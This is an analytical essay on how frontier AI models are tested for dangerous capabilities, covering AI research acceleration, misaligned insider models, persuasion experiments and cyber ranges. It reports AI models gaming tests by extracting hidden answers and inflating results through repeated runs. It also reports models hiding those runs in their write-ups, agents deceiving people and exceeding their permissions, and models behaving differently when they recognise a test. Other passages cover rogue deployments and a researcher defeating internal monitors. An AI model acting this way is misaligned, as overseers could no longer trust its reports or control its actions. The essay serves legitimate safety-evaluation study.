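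Long-range autonomy has a more immediate effect. If a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI proposes to require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI thus treats autonomy as something that makes other abilities more dangerous. This seems right, since a model that is skilled at hacking but needs instructions every few minutes is much easier to control than one that doesn't need them.

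### Models that speed up AI research

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a feedback loop in automated research, in which more capable AI does more of the research and the research produces more capable AI. Dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or biology, could then emerge before people can measure them or develop safeguards. In this account, the risk doesn't depend on misuse or misalignment, although either would make it worse.

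Two observers can see the same use of AI in research, such as an engineer handing code to a model, and differ in how alarming they find it, partly because they already hold different theories. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, some observers see the beginning of a feedback loop that the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964, while others see people using better tools.

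OpenAI set its High threshold at a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes models improve five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that pace, an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

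The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this signal comes too late, because seven months at five times the old pace would bring almost three years of progress before OpenAI had to stop. This is a good objection to the speed measure. A company could act earlier on the other condition, but it would first need a test that could identify a superhuman research scientist.

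### Measuring tasks by their length

METR's best-known measure of progress toward such a model is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. They then run the model on each task six times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

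p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in 12 hours, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR also times people who are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse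 when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Equal steps on this scale aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to predict when AI will manage month-long projects requires assuming that the time people take tracks difficulty for AI at lengths where there are few tasks to check it.

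By early 2026, the tests had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. When a model fails very few tasks, evaluators have little evidence of the task length at which its success rate starts to fall. Cotra, who had since joined METR, advised against taking the exact number literally, and METR now warns that results above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

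When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, its estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
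|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model could do research. But cheating also shows that the model can find a way around a restriction, which is worrying if the threat is a misaligned agent.

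METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, based on other test scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion was probably right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to raise the ceiling by adding much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks need human judges, which makes them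 slower to run and the scores easier to dispute.

### Can a model make a discovery?

Most time-horizon tasks have a known solution, while research often begins with deciding what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that covers a whole research project. The evaluators picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. They chose two models that had never seen the paper about it. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model's score was its method's improvement as a share of the human method's improvement.

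GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15 percent, while Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol would have scored 35 percent without a correction for its method making training much slower. Its small gain seems to have come from copying older methods that it had access to.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their own records show they knew this would inflate the score. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A company that used such a model as a researcher would have to check everything it reported, so the model would save less time than its apparent output suggests.

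The test is hard to reuse. Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. The test no longer measures invention when a model already knows the method, but the results were still informative. Even the models that knew the answer could not fully match the original result, so they evidently found it difficult to carry out a research idea as well as to come up with one.

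Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a similar result using a different method. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions.

These tests cover only three projects, so they can't show how models would do across AI research in general. They also measure whether a model can do a project alone. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers were using Sol throughout the development of new models, from fixing training systems to running experiments, and that Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after fairly vague instructions. Sol could therefore save its developer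 a great deal of time even if it were bad at coming up with new ideas.

### METR's objection to waiting for full automation

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate the work. In May, METR objected in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that AI could dramatically accelerate progress long before it automated everything. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

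Simple arithmetic supports METR. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, and the steps have to follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose that experiments take 80 percent of a project's time and AI carries them out ten times faster. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast, even though people still do the rest at their old speed. This calculation ignores other limits, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, so the real gain could be much smaller. But a company that tested only for full automation would not detect any of this gain.

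METR also criticized Anthropic's evidence. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so the survey could not distinguish employees who thought it 45 percent likely from those who thought it impossible.

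Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but following up only with people who gave worrying answers can push the result in only one direction. METR also thought it plausible that the survey's title and framing made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the ability out.

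METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Public use provides useful evidence about a released model, but a company deciding whether to release a new one doesn't have that evidence yet.

Anthropic also assumed in its case that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so that its automation could serve as an early warning for them. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it. AI companies can easily measure their own research, but this doesn't show that biology or hacking would be automated later.

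Anthropic's later assessments use a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which a model can reach without fully replacing researchers. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up and OpenAI's is fivefold. The 3.6-fold speed-up in the invented example above would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

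METR then studied the question with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra interpreted the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

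Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold may depend on what has to double. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.6 times the old one, and other factors, such as more computing power, caused the rest of the increase. Anthropic would then have crossed a threshold for total progress but not one for AI's own contribution.

Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An internal study avoids the main weakness of Epoch AI's test because it measures what AI does for real researchers, but the public has to trust the people who saw the data.

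### Misaligned models inside the company

A model used for research has access to its developer's code and computers without having to break in. In the third threat model, a misaligned model uses that access to sabotage research, weaken safeguards, or start copies of itself that nobody knows about.

For biological weapons, evaluators can assume a motive, because some people do want to build them, and test whether a model would help enough to matter. With a misaligned model, the motive is uncertain too. A new employee with the same access as the model could do a lot of damage, and companies mostly rely on employees not wanting to. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they couldn't do serious harm, so the argument for safety has to depend more on whether they would try and whether anyone would stop them.

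OpenAI lists several claims a developer could make about such a model: that it lacks the ability to act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would catch it, or that it has no means of causing harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation can support only the claim about ability.

In practice, developers combine these claims. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't think these points were enough, so they also examined the most likely pathways to sabotage one at a time. Anthropic made a later argument about misalignment in its August 2026 risk report.

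METR looked at motive, ability and safeguards together in a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

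When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions, and their motive was to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took extreme measures to gain lasting power. A threat model built around a careless and dishonest worker would have predicted the behavior METR found, but one built around a scheming AI with a long-term plan would have missed most of it.

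METR based these findings largely on real incidents and on cheating by models in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of what models are inclined to do or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, which METR (2026) defines as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation, is one reason to distrust benchmarks of inclination. A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it thinks someone is watching, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Evaluation awareness matters less for benchmarks of ability, because a model that solves a hard problem in a test can solve it whatever it suspects, and suspicion lowers its score only if the model is sandbagging.

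Tests provide less evidence about sabotage if the model recognizes them and behaves differently as a result. Suppose evaluators run 200 tests and see no sabotage. If every test is a fair sample of the model's ordinary behavior, they can be 95 percent confident that the model would sabotage fewer than 1.5 percent of such tasks. Now suppose the model recognized 180 of the tests and never misbehaves when it recognizes one. Only the other 20 tests are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 14 percent. If the model recognized all 200, the evaluators can't set an upper limit from these tests.

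Evaluators usually can't tell which 20 tests to count. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. It may also write down a suspicion that doesn't affect its behavior, so a high rate of such remarks doesn't prove the results are wrong. To find out, evaluators would have to compare the model's behavior with and without the suspicion.

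A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that takes the scenario for a puzzle or fiction might break rules it would respect in real work. Both errors are examples of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, because the score partly reflects whether the model recognized the test.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard such results are to interpret. METR saw the model reason about the test environment, cheat, and conceal misbehavior. It found this somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect these faults, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them.

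METR's confidence came from how OpenAI trained and monitored the model, which makes that reasoning more defensible. Without that basis, it could seem impossible to refute, since it treats bad behavior as reassuring and good behavior as alarming. OpenAI had watched the model closely in internal use and had avoided penalizing it for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions. With the same safeguards, a fall in misbehavior could be good news, but METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether it was. Testing a finished model before release doesn't give them that access.

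Real use provides a partial check, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect a test. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This check works only for misbehavior that someone notices. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought a current model would find this very hard, because it would have to plan in writing, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

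## Persuasion: one conversation or lasting influence

A misaligned model wouldn't need to evade a company's monitors if it could convince the people reading the alerts that nothing was wrong. This is one reason to test how persuasive models are, but most people who run such tests have focused on other dangers, such as propaganda and fraud. These harms differ in how many people must be persuaded and how long the effect must last, so a result that is alarming for one may not matter for another.

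| Harm | What has to happen | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mass political influence | Many people change their views a little, and the change lasts until they vote | Attitude change, together with persistence and reach (how many people get the message) |
| Fraud | A few of many targets hand over money or a password once | Compliance, meaning the share who do what the fraudster asks |
| Manipulation of key people | One official or executive does something harmful | Compliance with costly requests, among people with advisers and reasons to be suspicious |
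| Emotional dependence | A user keeps coming back and relies on the model more and more | Behavior and well-being over months |
| A model persuading its overseers | A reviewer approves something unsafe | How often experts make the wrong decision after reading the model's arguments |

A fraudster who contacts a million people and fools one in 1,000 has 1,000 victims, but a campaign that changes one vote in 1,000 will rarely change who wins. How long the persuasion lasts matters much less for fraud, because the money is gone even if the victim has second thoughts the next day. Donations are a partial test of compliance, because people give up real money, but giving to a well-known charity is easier to justify than paying a stranger.

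### How OpenAI measured persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion one of its four tracked risks in 2023. Around that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman in general, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

OpenAI rated models by comparing them with human persuaders. A Low model was as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a Medium model was as persuasive as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model would match a "country-wide change agent", a phrase that OpenAI did not explain in the threshold. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed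 it to release a model only if the risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI assumed that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, and that a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. The same scale therefore covered biased journalism, election campaigns and scams. But the thresholds didn't account for whether anyone would read the content.

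The early tests followed this scale. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated its text as just inside Medium. OpenAI also tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips changed opinions 78 percent as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with a person, so OpenAI rated its voice as Low.

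OpenAI also ranked models' arguments against arguments that people had written, and counted a model as superhuman if it reached the 95th percentile. A well-organized argument can rank highly without changing anyone's mind, so this measured persuasion less directly than asking people for their opinions before and after they read an argument. Google DeepMind's early tests of Gemini used one-to-one conversations, which are better for assessing the risk of fraud and the manipulation of individuals than the risk of mass influence.

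In January 2025 OpenAI was still running two persuasion evaluations with human participants. According to the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI ran both on a near-final version of the model and judged that the results still applied to the released version. It ran its other evaluations on the final model, but tests with people are harder to repeat for every small update.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking it

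In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and didn't add it to the research list. It said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them require society-wide solutions.

OpenAI did not state which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It may fail severity, because swinging an election doesn't directly kill thousands of people. It may also fail the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to repair, since voters can change their minds again. Measurability may also have played a part. An outside AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or hacking. This is reasonable, since the skill that spreads a conspiracy theory can also talk people out of one.

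OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports laws on labeling the source of AI content.

Parts of the old category survived under other names. In 2023 it included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. The 2025 research list mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore kept some interest in models that trick people while acting alone, but it stopped running pre-release tests of how much a model would help someone sway voters.

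Several critics objected to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it seemed a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their models approached them.

The most serious objection is that the harm may not stay mild or reversible. People who have been persuaded may see nothing to correct. A model at the old Critical level could convince the public, and perhaps OpenAI's own staff, that it was harmless. Society can't be relied on to correct an error if the model can persuade people that there isn't one.

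This objection is strong for a model at the Critical level but much weaker for the models OpenAI had in 2025, which it had rated no higher than Medium. OpenAI could have answered it by keeping the top threshold and dropping the lower ones. A change of opinion can also have consequences that outlast it, as when an election result stands for years after voters have forgotten the arguments that moved them.

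### The return of manipulation

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a threshold for manipulation. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament complained in April 2025 that the latest draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

The Code nevertheless covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework does too. OpenAI defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. These examples are narrower than those in 2023, when OpenAI also worried about scams and the theft of secrets.

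OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control, but not from manipulation. It prefers to monitor manipulation after release, which suits a threat model where outside propagandists use accounts that OpenAI can watch and close. Monitoring is of little use if the company running the chatbot does the manipulating, because the company would be monitoring itself.

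### AI against professional persuaders

Two experiments from 2026 show much more clearly what current models can do. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in four studies with 6,923 participants.

In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

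| Persuader | Advantages | Change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | A £10 bonus for the best | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour and a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Practice, and prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of topics and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
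| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | None of these | 13.9 points |

The AI seems to have won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limit cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Participants were also poor at recognizing when their partner had made things up.

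The fourth study tested behavior. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI was therefore about three times as effective, although this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers had to type and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the result doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than canvassers speaking to people on their doorsteps.

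Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants got another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount donated.

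On OpenAI's 2023 scale, an AI that beats champion debaters is clearly above Medium. The benchmark for the next level, High, was a country-wide change agent, and nobody has measured how persuasive such a person is in a 14-minute chat. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, it would have had to decide what High meant before releasing models like these.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hackenburg and coauthors paid people to have a conversation, but a company or government that wanted to influence the public would first have to get people talking about the right subject. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users soon noticed, but a more careful operator might do the same thing subtly.

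Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work. They built a chatbot that resembled the popular commercial ones and recruited 3,160 people from among registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks in which participants got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks:

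- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign's effect on a vote could be zero.

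The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose basic income because it relates to everyday topics like jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

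Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, which presumably made them easier to ignore. They had a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users might object. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also detect this behavior by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

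### Combining strength, reach and persistence

The two experiments are compatible because they measured different parts of the same pathway. For a campaign of open conversations, a rough estimate of the effect on a vote is

change in the vote = share of voters reached × change per person reached × share of the change that lasts

Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that 5 percent of voters have one openly persuasive conversation, that it moves them by 21 percentage points, and that half of the change lasts until election day. Across all voters, the shift would be about half a percentage point. That could decide a very close election, but it is far smaller than the headline figure of 21 points.

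Reach is probably the hardest of the three to increase. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on how to vote. OpenAI's 2023 assumption that effort is the bottleneck therefore looks doubtful for chatbots. It may fit social media posts or text messages better, since a campaign can send those without waiting for someone to ask a question.

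The comparison between 1 point and 21 also exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but measured the covert campaign's effect when many of its messages were days or weeks old. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the attitude changes in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after ten months, not much more than the covert campaign achieved. The covert effect would probably fade too, so this doesn't show that the two are equally strong. Among people who'd had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, which is consistent with recent messages having a larger effect.

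### How close the evidence comes to catastrophe

The covert experiment is fairly reassuring about one threat, a company that quietly changes a chatbot's instructions to promote a single policy. Persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in a heated election, because few people have firm views on basic income. But a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive, and people may come to discuss politics with chatbots much more often. The experiment also can't show what would happen if one company shaped its users' views on many subjects for years.

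For fraud, the donation study is more relevant and more worrying. A fraudster needs only one payment, so an effect that disappears within four months can still harm the victim. However, the sums were tiny, and participants had no reason to suspect deception. A better test would measure whether people give up something they want to keep, with the usual warnings in place.

Neither experiment tests whether a model could manipulate a president or a general, because an average over thousands of strangers is little guide to how one well-advised person would respond. Neither measures emotional dependence. Participants in the covert experiment used the same chatbot for about three months, but the researchers asked them about trust and opinions, not loneliness or reliance. People could also gradually lose influence by leaving more and more decisions to AI, without any change in their political views.

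Overseers are different because they have to read what the model writes, so the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues found, reaching people at all, would not protect a company from its own model. Expertise may help less than one would hope, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. But safety staff know far more about their work than most voters know about policy, and they have reason to expect deception.

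One simple precaution would be to limit how much a model can write to its reviewers, since the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to keep to human length and speed. Even then it changed opinions by nearly 10 points, so a limit would reduce the danger but not remove it. To test the threat directly, a company could have its safety staff review a model's work, some of it deliberately flawed, and measure how often the model persuaded them to approve the flawed parts.

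## Cyberattacks: evaluations that assume a human attacker

It is easier to tell whether a hack has worked than whether an argument has changed someone's mind, because a hacker either gets into a system or doesn't. In the usual threat model, a person chooses a target and uses an AI model to attack it faster, more cheaply or with less skill. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of an annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals much but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

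Recent attacks fit this threat model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

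The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and then added cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack.

According to The Decoder, the institute has 95 capture-the-flag challenges that test skills such as exploiting memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware. It names the four difficulty levels after kinds of people, from "Technical non-expert" to "Expert", so readers can infer from a score what kind of person the model could replace. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the expert challenges on average. But each challenge covers a single problem, and someone attacking a company also has to decide which problem to work on next.

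Cyber ranges test that too, and evaluators often give partial credit for each step a model completes. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step of "The Last Ones", the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

### What the tests take for granted

| Assumption about | Common choice in a test | Where the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
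| Defenders | Nobody is watching | Too high for a target with a security team |
| Starting access | The model begins inside the network | Too high for an attacker who still has to get in |
| Cost | A limit on computing per attempt | Too low for an attacker who can spend more |
| Attempts | Several tries at the same target | Too high if the first failure gives the attacker away |
| Safeguards | Switched off | Too high for someone using the public version |
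| Target | The tester chooses it | No evidence of what a model might attack unasked |

AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. The ranges also started after the attacker had gained access to the network. That starting point is reasonable if the attacker is an insider or has bought a stolen password, but it leaves out gaining access, which is the first stage of many attacks.

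The limit on computing represents the attacker's budget. AISI found that raising it changed both how capable models seemed and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of AISI's runs on The Last Ones allowed 100 million tokens.

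Developers also differ in how many attempts they allow. OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while many other tests report the success rate for a single attempt. As with the replication tests, counting the best of many attempts makes sense only if the attacker's failures would go unnoticed.

Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could do with a stolen model, or with a public one after defeating its filters. It overstates the danger from anyone else. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

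Safeguards offer less protection when anyone can download a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The institute found that two recent models of this kind were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, someone could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by about spring 2027. But the institute warned that it could not predict from this measurement whether open models would match the larger jumps of 2026.

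### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as a company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak path for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

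| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Only in May, Axios had reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that companies still needed people to get results from the best hacking models of the time. A threat model that assumes a skilled person must guide every stage of the attack is therefore out of date, at least for networks like this one.

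GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that in only about one experiment in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than that. But the runs don't show how often it would succeed on other networks, because companies' networks differ much more than repeated runs on one network do.

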